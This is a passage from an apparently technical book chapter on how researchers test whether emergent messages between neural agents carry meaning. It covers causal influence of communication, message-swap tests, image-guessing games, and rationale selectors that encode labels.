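The GE group used regressions to test whether the tumour model's symbols predict facts about the tumour. Symbols can pass that test even if nothing else in the model uses them, which is a real possibility in a model with a bypass. A year earlier, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) described agents whose messages were informative but had almost no effect.

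"On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication" splits communication into two behaviours. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent makes it act differently than a blank message would. In the invented hospital, the sender shows positive signalling because its messages depend on the ward, and the receiver shows positive listening because replacing 7 with 3 changes the diagnosis.

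Both definitions are loose, and most agents meet them to some degree. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version that accounts for how sensitive the listener is to different messages.

### The matrix games

In a matrix game, two agents each choose an action, and a table lists what each of them earns for every combination. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. Lowe and colleagues added a free channel for messages, so that a round went like this:

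1. The program draws a table of random payoffs for each agent. Both agents see both tables.
2. One agent sends a symbol. The other sees it and sends one back.
3. Both act at the same time and collect their payoffs.

The smallest games had two actions per agent and four symbols, and the largest had eight actions and ten symbols. The researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE and used each agent's payoff to reward both its action and its message. The agents' interests partly conflicted, but they still had a reason to communicate, because an agent that knows the other's next move can choose a better action.

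When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to signal. With new payoffs each round, their messages began to predict their actions. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The result is 0 if the message gives no information about the action, and with two actions it can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Trained agents scored 0.19 in the smallest games and 0.54 in the largest, while random messages scored 0.001 and 0.016.

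Anyone who stopped there would probably conclude that the agents had learned to announce their moves. But Lowe and colleagues also trained agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent received a random symbol in place of the one that the other had sent, so signalling couldn't possibly help. The messages predicted the actions just as well:

| Training | Consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Payoff, 2 actions |
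|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The payoffs are also the same within the margin of error, so the agents gained nothing measurable from receiving real messages.

### Where the signalling came from

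The last two rows of the table point to the cause. Each agent was one network with shared layers and two linear outputs, one for the action and one for the message, each computed from weighted sums of the last shared layer. To choose actions well, the network has to arrange that layer so that a weighted sum can separate situations that call for different actions. The message output uses the same layer, so its input is already organized by action.

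Suppose the shared layer outputs one number $h$, near +1 when the agent is about to go left and near −1 when about to go right. The message output has two arbitrary weights, so that symbol A scores $0.8h$ and symbol B scores $-0.3h$, and the agent sends the symbol with the higher score. It will send A before every left and B before every right, even though its message weights were never trained. This is why leaving the message output untrained barely changed the consistency. Giving messages their own network removed most of the consistency, but 0.124 remains in the games with four actions, although the paper says that it disappears completely.

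To find out why the agents didn't use information that was available to them, the researchers trained separate classifiers to predict an agent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message made little difference, because both agents could see both payoff tables, which already contained the information in the message.

Lowe and colleagues suspect that the same thing can happen whenever actions and messages share layers, though they don't claim it happens often. One example would be a diagnostic network that uses shared layers to produce two outputs, a diagnosis and an explanatory symbol. Its symbols would tend to match its diagnoses even if the symbols had no influence on them. So a good match between message and output is weak evidence that the message explains the output.

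### Causal influence of communication

To measure listening directly, the researchers proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. For one game, with everything else the receiver sees held fixed, it is

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \sum_{m} p(m)\sum_{a} p(a\mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a)=\sum_{m} p(m)\,p(a\mid m)$$

This is mutual information again, but $a$ is now the receiver's action. The researcher estimates $p(a\mid m)$ by intervening, feeding the receiver every possible message in turn and recording how its action probabilities change. The score is the average over many games.

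Take two messages, A and B, and two actions, left and right. The receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and the sender sends each message half the time. Overall, then, $p(\text{left}) = 0.5$. Message A contributes

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

and B contributes the same by symmetry. Weighting each by a half gives a CIC of about 0.37. If the message fully determined the action, the CIC would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the receiver went left 70% of the time whatever it received, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm 0, and the CIC 0.

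The calculation treats each game separately, whereas an older measure, instantaneous coordination, first pools messages and actions from all games. Pooling can hide one agent's response to another's messages. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other picks the best reply. If the best reply to "left" is left in half of the games and right in the other half, the pooled announcements and replies look unrelated, even though the second agent responds to every announcement.

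CIC can also understate how much a receiver listens, because the formula weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it in that game. If the sender in the example sends A 99% of the time, the CIC drops from 0.37 to about 0.02, although the receiver behaves exactly as before. If the sender always sends A, the CIC is 0. It would also be 0 in the hospital example, where the sender never chooses between 7 and 3 at random. With the formula as printed, a receiver that listens can therefore score 0, although Lowe and colleagues describe CIC as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening, and the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats this.

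Weighting all messages equally solves the problem. Lowe and colleagues may have done this, because their published scores don't quite match their formula. In the smallest games, which use four symbols, they give a message with no effect a score of 1.386, or $\ln 4$, but the formula would give 0. A message's effect is therefore the amount by which its score exceeds this floor. The excess averaged 0.022 in the smallest games, 0.005 in the middle ones and 0.000 in the largest. In the smallest games, 89% of the scores were within 2% of the floor, and in the largest 99.9% were.

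Other agents do use the messages they receive. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) gave one agent a fruit and the other a choice of two tools. The agents took turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picked a tool, and both won if it was the better tool for the fruit. Agents trained without communication picked correctly 84.8% of the time, since some tools are useful for most fruits, while agents trained with communication reached 96.9%. By a measure related to CIC that weights the alternative messages equally, each agent influenced the other at least once in 88% of games, against 1.4% without communication. Unlike in the matrix games, each agent had information that the other couldn't see.

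### Tampering with a message

CIC requires trying every message, which is feasible with four symbols but not with long sentences or lists of real numbers. In those cases, researchers usually replace the message in one of four ways and compare the outputs.

| Test | What the receiver gets | What a changed output shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | nothing, or zeros | the receiver reacts to the presence of a message | whether the content matters |
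| Randomising | noise, or a random symbol | the message is connected to the output | whether the noise merely broke something |
| Swap | a real message from another input | the content matters | which part of the content, and what it means |
| Substitution | a message that differs in one chosen respect | the output depends on that respect | how the message encodes it |

Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on removing messages to test whether a receiver uses them. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, so a receiver may fail when it gets zeros even if the real messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one system with the channel and another without it. This avoids unfamiliar inputs and shows whether a system can manage without messages, but it doesn't show whether one already trained with them relies on them.

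Some recent systems let one language model pass another its key-value cache, the numbers it stores while reading a text, instead of a written message. Developers have credited the resulting gains to the sender's "latent thoughts". In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced these caches in a system called LatentMAS while it answered questions from medical exams. Accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points when the cache was set to zeros, but by only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance, when the cache came from a different question. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that the receiver used what the sender had worked out about the question.

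Random messages can be even more misleading. Cheng and colleagues also tried random numbers that matched the real cache's mean and variance in every layer, but not its structure. On the same exam questions, the system then got none of 2,500 answers right, although guessing among four options would get about 625. This test shows only that the cache is connected to the answer. Random symbols are less of a problem when the vocabulary is small, because the receiver has processed every symbol before, but a random sequence can still be one that no sender would produce.

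A swap avoids most of this, because the replacement is a real message. If researchers shuffle messages among the test cases, the receiver gets the same collection of messages as before, each paired with the wrong case. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use such a control with discrete symbols, feeding an agent its own symbol from another episode. This keeps the symbols' statistics but breaks their connection with the current episode.

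When swapping a message changes nothing, the message may lack useful content, or the receiver may not need it. Cheng and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the sender facts that the receiver couldn't know, which paired invented names with invented code words. The receiver then had to say which of four names went with a given word. On one model, the LatentMAS receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the cache for that question, but only 166 with a cache from another question. In about 64% of the swapped cases, it gave the answer that the other question's facts supported, compared with 21–23% when the cache held irrelevant facts. So LatentMAS can transmit content, and the receiver didn't need it on the exam questions. Another system, C2C, got about 23% right on the same kind of test with either the correct or the swapped cache, and the researchers found no sign that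 its messages carried the facts.

The tests can also disagree because two effects cancel out. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that messages between copies of a small language model lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by 1.00 point, which looks like no effect. But messages from other problems lowered it by 6.17 points. Receiving any message therefore did harm, and the content of the right message recovered 5.17 points. The experiment used only 100 problems, and both effects changed direction in a larger model, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, the result shows that a test that only removes messages can miss a receiver that uses their content.

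### Messages between diffusion language models

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and revises it over many passes, whereas most language models write one word after another. The researchers had one such model send another a message of four vectors, each with 128 numbers, while the models were still revising their answers. They kept the language models fixed and trained only the parts that write and read messages.

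In the first task, the answer depended on a chain of two to four facts, split between the two models. In the second, one model knew which of ten slots to look up and the other had the table of codes. The third task, QASC, used science questions with eight answer choices, and each model got one of the two facts needed to answer.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
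|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Table lookup | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the chain task, accuracy stayed near chance when the receiver got a message from another example, zeros, random vectors or its own message, so the gain came from the message's content. On the science questions, the receiver did far worse with a wrong message than with no message. Extra computation or a generally helpful set of numbers couldn't explain that, because the wrong message provided both.

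In the more specific substitution test, the researchers changed one fact on the sender's side and left everything the receiver could see unchanged. The answer changed in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it was the one that the new fact called for. The 72.9% figure equals the original accuracy, presumably because the test examples came in pairs that differed only in that fact, so changing the fact turned each example into its partner. It therefore adds little to the accuracy result. In at least 16.5% of cases, the answer changed but not to the one that the new fact called for, so the receiver responded to the fact more often than it used it correctly.

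This is good evidence for both links, from the fact to the message and from the message to the answer. The result is less surprising because training on the chain task explicitly rewarded messages that distinguished one version of a fact from the other. Gazzaev and colleagues say that they trained the channel with supervision and didn't wait to see whether communication would emerge.

Swapping messages also can't show whether a message conveys a reason or only a code for the answer's label. For the science questions, the researchers first trained the sender to preserve the correct option's label in its messages. Such a message might convey the scientific fact or just "option C". Either would help the receiver when correct and mislead it when taken from a question with a different answer. All the swapped messages came from questions with a different answer label, so the results fit both possibilities.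 A better test would use messages from unrelated questions whose correct option has the same label. If accuracy held up, the receiver was using the label and didn't need the fact.

In the table task, one model's first message specified which slot the other should look up, so it affected the final answer only through the reply. When the models could exchange messages only once, at the end, accuracy fell to 10.8%, because the model with the table had to reply before receiving the request. On the science questions, where neither model had to wait for the other, a single late exchange gave 87.8% accuracy, higher than four exchanges did. CIC as Lowe and colleagues computed it covers only the receiver's next action, so it would need to be extended to detect an effect that takes two steps.

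None of these tests shows what the vectors mean. The researchers know which fact they changed because they wrote it into the sender's text. Given a new message without that text, they couldn't say which fact it carried, and they don't claim that the messages are readable. If the messages were in English, they could change a word and predict the new answer, as other researchers have tried with English descriptions of a model's activations. Zhang and Emu describe a method that could partly substitute for this when the messages are vectors. It starts with a message from another example, puts back one piece of the right message at a time, and measures how far the answer recovers. This can show where in the message the useful content is, but not what it means.

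## Image-guessing agents whose symbols do not track what the pictures show

Swapping messages can show that a receiver depends on them, but to interpret a message we also need to know what in the input made the sender choose it. Photographs are useful for studying this because people can see what a photograph shows and have a clear idea of what a symbol for it should mean. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had two networks play a signalling game with photographs, and the symbols partly matched ordinary categories.

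### One photograph out of two

The pictures showed 463 kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars, from 20 broader categories such as animals and vehicles. In each round, the program picked two kinds at random, took a photograph of each and made one photograph the target. Unlike in the usual version of the game, the sender got both photographs, with the target first. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver had to pick the target from the same two photographs, shown in random order.

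An image network already trained to classify labelled photographs turns each picture into a list of 1,000 or 4,096 numbers, and the agents work with these lists instead of the pixels.

The agents won 99–100% of test rounds. To test whether the symbols matched categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the kinds of thing by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They then measured the groups' purity, which is the share of things that belong to the most common category in their group. The best sender used 58 of its 100 symbols and reached 46% purity, compared with 19% when the researchers shuffled the symbols. Its symbols therefore carried information about categories, but someone who guessed a thing's category from its symbol alone would have been wrong more than half the time.

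A sender with a different design used only two symbols and still won 99% of rounds. To win that often, it must compare the two pictures, so that a symbol means something like "the more animal-like one", or perhaps "the greener one". The researchers describe the symbols as a noisy version of "living" and "non-living", but this can't be literally true. If each symbol named a type of thing, the receiver could win at most 75% of rounds, because both photographs would be of the same type at least half the time and it would then have to guess.

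To push the agents towards concepts, the researchers then gave the receiver different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. The sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so details of a particular picture no longer helped. Purity rose in all four settings shared by the two experiments, for example from 41% to 45%, which the paper counts as the expected improvement. But purity also depends on how many symbols the sender uses and how often it uses each one. The margin over shuffled symbols fell in three of the four settings, in this example from 23 points to 21.

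The paper also reports a test with human raters, for which the sender alternated between playing the game and learning to name pictures with 100 English labels. The researchers then switched the game to new photographs, most of which didn't prominently show any of the labelled things. People took the receiver's place and saw two pictures and the English word for the sender's symbol. They picked the right picture 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All ten raters understood "dolphin" as a stretch of sea, and eight understood "fence" as a patch of land. The test used only rounds that the trained receiver had already won. It shows that labels taught by people can extend to new pictures, but it doesn't show whether people could read symbols that the agents had invented.

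### Agents that agree with each other but not with their input

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game and trained each one 100 times from different random starting weights. They wanted to know how the agents represented the pictures internally. Comparing activations directly doesn't work, because the first number in one network has nothing to do with the first number in another. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares similarities instead. For each network, it calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures, which gives a list $s$. The score for networks $A$ and $B$ is the rank correlation of their lists:

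$$\rho_{A/B} = \mathrm{Spearman}(s_A, s_B)$$

Suppose network $A$ gives two dogs a similarity of 0.9, a chair and the first dog 0.2, and the chair and the second dog 0.1. If $B$ gives the same pairs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the order is the same and the score is 1. If $B$ gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the order is reversed and the score is −1.

In the game with identical photographs, the successful agents scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with their input. The four pairs that failed to communicate stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver) and scored 0.39 with each other. Learning to communicate apparently moved both agents away from the image network's pattern of similarities and towards a shared pattern of their own.

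The agents never had to tell one dog from another, but this does not seem to have happened because they stopped distinguishing dogs. That should have made pictures of the same kind of thing more alike, and they became less alike. Such pictures were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair in the input, but only 0.57 in the sender. The similarity of two avocados dropped from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a telephone and a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

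The game with different photographs, which was designed to encourage concepts, helped a little. Pictures of the same kind of thing still drifted apart, but less, and pictures from the same broad category became slightly more alike. The scores with the input were still only 0.40 and 0.37. In 100 runs, only 19 pairs of agents learned to win at least 80% of rounds.

### Winning with pictures of nothing

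Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on random noise. These are the results for the best run of each game, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained with | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on photographs could signal to each other which of two patches of noise was the target. Even agents trained to match different pictures of the same thing did slightly better on noise than on the task they were trained for.

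When the pictures are noise, with no dogs, chairs or other objects to name, the sender still chooses symbols and the receiver still acts on them correctly. So even if symbol 12 usually accompanies pictures of dogs, glossing it as "dog" doesn't fully explain how the agents use it. At most, the sender chooses symbol 12 because of some feature that dogs tend to have, and noise can have that feature too.

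Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the agents compare low-level properties of the pictures, but the noise test alone doesn't establish that. The noise seems to have replaced the image network's list of numbers, not the pixels, since the paper says that the noise's variance makes no difference once each list is scaled to the same length. Some of those numbers may well depend on whether a picture shows a dog. An agent that used them to send "the more dog-like one" could also tell two random lists apart, because one would happen to score higher. The similarity scores make this charitable reading less likely, since agents that relied on dog-like features should not have made their representations of dog pictures less similar.

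In another test, the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, and the sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. They take this as a sign that the sender compares the inputs rather than naming them. However, any successful sender has to change its symbol here, because otherwise the receiver would get the same information whichever input was the target. Even a sender with fixed names for dogs and chairs would change its symbol when the target switched from a dog to a chair. Keeping the target and changing the other picture would be more informative, because a fixed name would stay the same while a comparison would often change.

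The noise test can't be applied directly to the chest X-ray classifier, because noise has no correct diagnosis. It works in the guessing game because a guess between any two different inputs, even meaningless ones, has a right answer.

### The reward pays for telling inputs apart

The guessing game rewards the agents only when the receiver picks the target. If the sender sent A when the target was the brighter picture and B when it was the darker one, and the receiver picked accordingly, they would win every round unless the pictures were equally bright. This strategy would also work on pictures of random noise and of objects that never appeared in training.

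A code that names concepts would do slightly worse. With 463 kinds of thing and 100 symbols, each symbol has to cover four or five kinds. In about 0.8% of rounds, both pictures would get the same symbol and the receiver would have to guess. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so the agents would lose about one round in 250. The reward therefore doesn't favor codes that name concepts. Many different codes earn the same reward and the agents need to find only one, so their success doesn't determine which code they use. The features behind these codes needn't be correlated, as ward and fever are in the hospital example. A code based on brightness can succeed even if brightness is unrelated to whether a picture shows a dog.

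Adding more pictures doesn't remove the problem. Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, studied Havrylov and Titov's version of the game, in which the receiver must find the target among 128 pictures. The sender gets only the target, so it can't compare it with the other pictures. But it can send a hash, a short code computed from an item's details so that different items almost always get different codes. Even nearly identical computer files usually have unrelated hashes. With up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, the sender had roughly ten billion possible messages, far more than it needed. Mihai and Hare call hashing an optimal, if very unhuman, way to play.

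To test whether the messages conveyed the class of the target picture, the researchers had the receiver rank all 128 pictures, which showed ten classes of object. If a message conveys the class, other pictures of that class should also rank highly. With full knowledge of the class, all of the top five would belong to it. With a nearly perfect hash, about 1.4 of the top five would, because the target takes one place and each of the other four has a one-in-ten chance of showing the same class. The paper gives this figure as about 1.0, which is too low.

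The results were 1.84 with an image network trained on labelled photographs, 1.66 with a random, untrained one, and 1.53 when the network learned only by playing the game. The last result is barely better than a hash, and it casts doubt on the purity scores from 2016. Those agents used an image network trained on human labels, so some of the match between symbols and categories may have come from the labels rather than from the need to communicate.

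### Vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, replaced photographs with 64 simple objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. This let them check what every symbol stood for. One agent, A-BOT, knew the object, and the other, Q-BOT, had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each exchange, Q-BOT sent a symbol and A-BOT replied with one. After two exchanges, Q-BOT answered. They trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

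| A-BOT's symbols | Q-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's memory | Known objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 12 | 3 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 3 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, A-BOT's two replies mostly did not depend on the questions and together formed a code for the object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. This did not work for new objects, because the agents had not learned codes for them in training.

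A-BOT had a vocabulary of 12 symbols, exactly enough to give each colour, shape and style its own, but the agents didn't use it that way. Q-BOT conveyed its whole task in the first round, and A-BOT's two replies identified a pair of attributes only in combination, so the second symbol had no meaning by itself.

The symbols lined up with attributes only when A-BOT had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. Without that memory, it couldn't combine two replies into one code, so each reply had to answer the question just asked. Symbol 1 always meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after a question about shape. Even with this code, a reader needs the question to interpret the answer. This setup changed both A-BOT's vocabulary and its memory, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

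A simpler game shows how rare such orderly codes are. A sender must identify each of the 64 objects with three symbols from a vocabulary of four. There are 64 possible messages, so there are $64! \approx 1.3 \times 10^{89}$ ways to give each object its own. In an orderly code, each position stands for one attribute and each symbol in that position for one value. There are $3! \times (4!)^3 = 82{,}944$ of these, about one in $10^{84}$. Training doesn't pick codes at random, so this fraction isn't the probability of getting an orderly one, but all $64!$ codes earn the same reward.

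The agents in all three arrangements of Kottur and colleagues' experiment got every known object right, and their accuracy differed only on new objects. Testing on new cases can therefore expose some unreadable codes, but it wouldn't expose the brightness rule, which works equally well on new and old pictures.

### Do harder games produce concepts?

An obvious reply is that these games are too easy, and that agents would need concepts if shortcuts stopped working. Mihai and Hare tried to block hashing by rotating the sender's picture or adding noise to it, and by having an agent guess the rotation as a second task. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, repeated this with seven runs per model. They also tried cropping and recolouring the picture separately for each agent, so that no two copies matched pixel for pixel. These are the results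 when the image network learned only from the training games:

| Game | Success | Pictures of target's class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | 1.50 |
| Noise in sender's picture | 94% | 1.51 |
| Sender's picture rotated | 92% | 1.59 |
| Sender also guesses the rotation | 72% | 2.05 |
| Picture altered separately for each agent | 72% | 2.00 |
| Separate alterations and rotation guessing | 53% | 2.22 |

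The harder games made the code reflect objects more, but the agents succeeded considerably less often. The 2.22 is still much closer to the 1.4 of a hash than to 5. In the hardest game, the target was in the receiver's top five 92% of the time, compared with the 36% expected from knowing only the class, so the messages must contain other information too. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that this could be meaningful attributes or just a more robust hash.

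Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) give a stronger reply in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*. They trained agents on 1.3 million photographs, without a pretrained image network, and repeated the noise test with 128 candidates and one symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048. Agents that had received identical pictures in training found the target 91–93% of the time with photographs and 43–85% with noise. When the researchers cropped, recoloured and blurred the training pictures separately for each agent, success was about 82% with photographs and 0.8% with noise, the rate expected from guessing. These agents also found the target 72–74% of the time with photographs from 80 new categories.

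So the 2018 noise result isn't inevitable. Still, failure on noise is weaker evidence that symbols stand for concepts than success on noise was that they don't. Separate cropping forces the agents to rely on properties that different parts of a picture share, such as texture. Patches of random noise all have similar textures, so agents whose symbols encode texture would fail the noise test, just as agents whose symbols encode concepts such as dogs would. Dessì and colleagues call their symbols partially interpretable, which seems about right.

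Using distractors (the wrong pictures) that are more similar to the target can make the symbols track what the pictures show more closely or less closely. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) defines four levels of difficulty by how closely the distractors resemble the target. If all the pictures show dogs, a symbol for "dog" doesn't help, and the sender needs to convey the breed or some other detail, which might again be brightness.

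Changing the task may help more. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to reproduce the input, and the loss grows with the distance between its output and the original. If the inputs are numbers, a message that covers 1 and 2 lets the receiver answer 1.5, with a squared error of 0.25, while one that covers 1 and 9 leads to the answer 5 and an error of 16. Grouping similar inputs under one message therefore lowers the loss, which isn't so when the receiver only has to pick the right candidate. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) derives this result mathematically and offers it as an insight into why agents succeed on noise. But "similar" here means close by the distance the loss uses, and two pictures can have similar pixels without showing the same thing.

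Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025), in *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, tested receivers that group a message's symbols at random, differently each time. In earlier work, such receivers had communicated very accurately about simple lists of attributes. Kato and colleagues had them communicate about strings of nested brackets instead. With one type of bracket, the random receivers still did reasonably well, but with several types they tended to do worse than the other receivers, because the order in which brackets had opened mattered. This supports the idea that complex tasks leave fewer workable codes. The result concerns how symbols combine, though, not whether any symbol matches a concept.

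In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence about pictures. They trained agents on an ordinary guessing game with photographs, then trained an image generator to rebuild each photograph from its eight-symbol message. On 5,000 held-out photographs, they used an image network trained without text to measure how similar the rebuilt pictures were to the originals. The score was 0.247 for the agents' messages, 0.022 for random symbols and 0.438 for captions written by people. If the messages were arbitrary hashes, they should score no better than random symbols, because the generator couldn't decode a new message that had nothing in common with those it had learned. The messages must therefore have some regular connection with what the pictures look like.

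That result is more encouraging than the noise test, but it doesn't justify reading a symbol as "dog". The generator can use any regularity in the messages, including colours and layouts, and it may fill in plausible details that the message lacks. It also replaces the original receiver, so the experiment can't show which recoverable information that receiver used to pick a picture.

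## Explanations trained as messages, and how selected words can encode the label

In the photograph games, someone had to work out what the agents' symbols meant. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola published a design whose messages consist of pieces of the input instead. As in Camburu's imagined film-review model, a selector passes a few words of a text to a predictor, which has to answer from them alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate answers and penalises long or scattered selections. Anyone can read the selected words without an explanation, but the predictor may respond to something other than what they say.

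### The Explanation Game

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, apply this idea to existing classifiers and borrow its structure from Lewis's signalling game. There are three players:

1. The classifier $C$ reads an input $x$ and outputs a prediction.
2. The explainer $E$ gets the input, the prediction and sometimes the classifier's internal activations. It sends a few words from the input, in no particular order.
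3. The layperson $L$, which can be a person or a network, has to guess the classifier's prediction from the message.

The communication success rate, or CSR, is the share of $N$ inputs on which the guess is right:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't. The score doesn't depend on the true answer, so a layperson who repeats the classifier's mistakes is still scored as correct.

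The machine layperson was a simple linear model that added up a weight for each word. The researchers kept it weak because a powerful model might succeed even with bad explanations. On film reviews, with ten words per message, it matched the classifier 67.3% of the time when the words were chosen at random. This rose to 86.3% with the words the prediction was most sensitive to (the gradient method) and 93.1% with the words the classifier's attention mechanism weighted most heavily.

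The success rate rose as messages grew longer, then fell, even though a layperson who gets the whole review also gets the ten words. The explainer's choice of words conveys some of the classifier's reading of the review, and sending the whole review removes that information. So even in ordinary use, part of the message lies in which words the explainer selected, in addition to what the words mean.

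### Training the explainer and the layperson together

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson jointly to maximise their success. The pair could then settle on a trivial protocol, such as sending "the" for every positive review and "of" for every negative one, and the CSR could reach 100%. To guard against this, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer part of the time, so that by the end of training it saw the prediction in only 20% of cases. They added a loss term that rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal activations, to tie its messages to the classifier's process.

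They then showed messages from 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs to human annotators. For the sentence pairs, the classifier had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The layperson saw the whole second sentence and selected words from the first. These are the success rates:

| Explainer | Reviews, people | Reviews, machine | Pairs, people | Pairs, machine |
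|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.8% | 72.5% |
| Attention | 89.3% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Trained with the machine layperson | 96.8% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |
| Words highlighted by people | – | – | 83.3% | 83.5% |

On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer beat the others with fewer than three words per message. On sentence pairs, its machine partner, a linear model, recovered 93.5% of the predictions from the messages, while people recovered only 58.0%. Words that people had highlighted worked equally well for the machine and for people. The gap suggests that the explainer and its partner share a private code, though the linear model may also have learned real patterns that people don't notice.

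Treviso and Martins conclude only that sentence pairs need more sophisticated explainers, but their precautions still leave ways for the explainer to encode the label in the words it selects. Banning common words leaves thousands of others that could serve as signals. The explainer can infer the hidden prediction from the text, and the extra loss term trains it to reproduce the activations from which the classifier calculates its answer.

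The human scores are also hard to interpret. People who saw the jointly trained explainer's messages gave the correct answer for 70% of the sentence pairs but matched the classifier on only 58%. They seem to have judged the sentences for themselves instead of inferring the classifier's prediction. Even a perfect CSR would show only that a reader can recover the prediction, and the researchers treat CSR as a measure of plausibility. An explainer that sends "awful" with each negative prediction would score well whether or not the classifier used that word.

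### Signalling by punctuation

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how a selector and a predictor can succeed even when the selector picks no evidence, because its choice of words can encode the label. Suppose the selector picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor then only has to check which end of the text the word came from. The selector could also pick a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

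They offer these as possibilities, and what they observed was less clear-cut. On beer reviews rated for appearance, the 2016 design tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have divided the colours into two groups, one for each label. It was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. The researchers call this a clue, which seems fair because a beer's colour can also be a real reason to like its appearance.

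Their next experiment gives better evidence. A classifier read the whole review and passed its predicted label to the selector, which then chose about eight words. The predictor reached 87.0% accuracy from those words, practically the same as with the full text. A separate network trained on the remaining words reached 85.8%, compared with only 83.1% when the researchers removed random words instead. The selector had therefore removed less evidence from the review than random removal did, yet the predictor almost always recovered the full-text prediction from the selected words.

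Their remedy is a third network that tries to predict the answer from the unselected words, with a penalty for the selector when it succeeds. Accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6%, while accuracy from the selected words stayed at 85.3%. On another set of beer reviews, the share of selected words that were in sentences people had marked as relevant rose from 68% to 86%. Treviso and Martins object that this favours longer explanations, which people find harder to use. A worse problem is that the penalty forces the selector to take evidence but doesn't stop it from signalling the answer through which evidence it takes.

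### One pixel that names a digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case of selected pixels encoding the label. They tested L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image.

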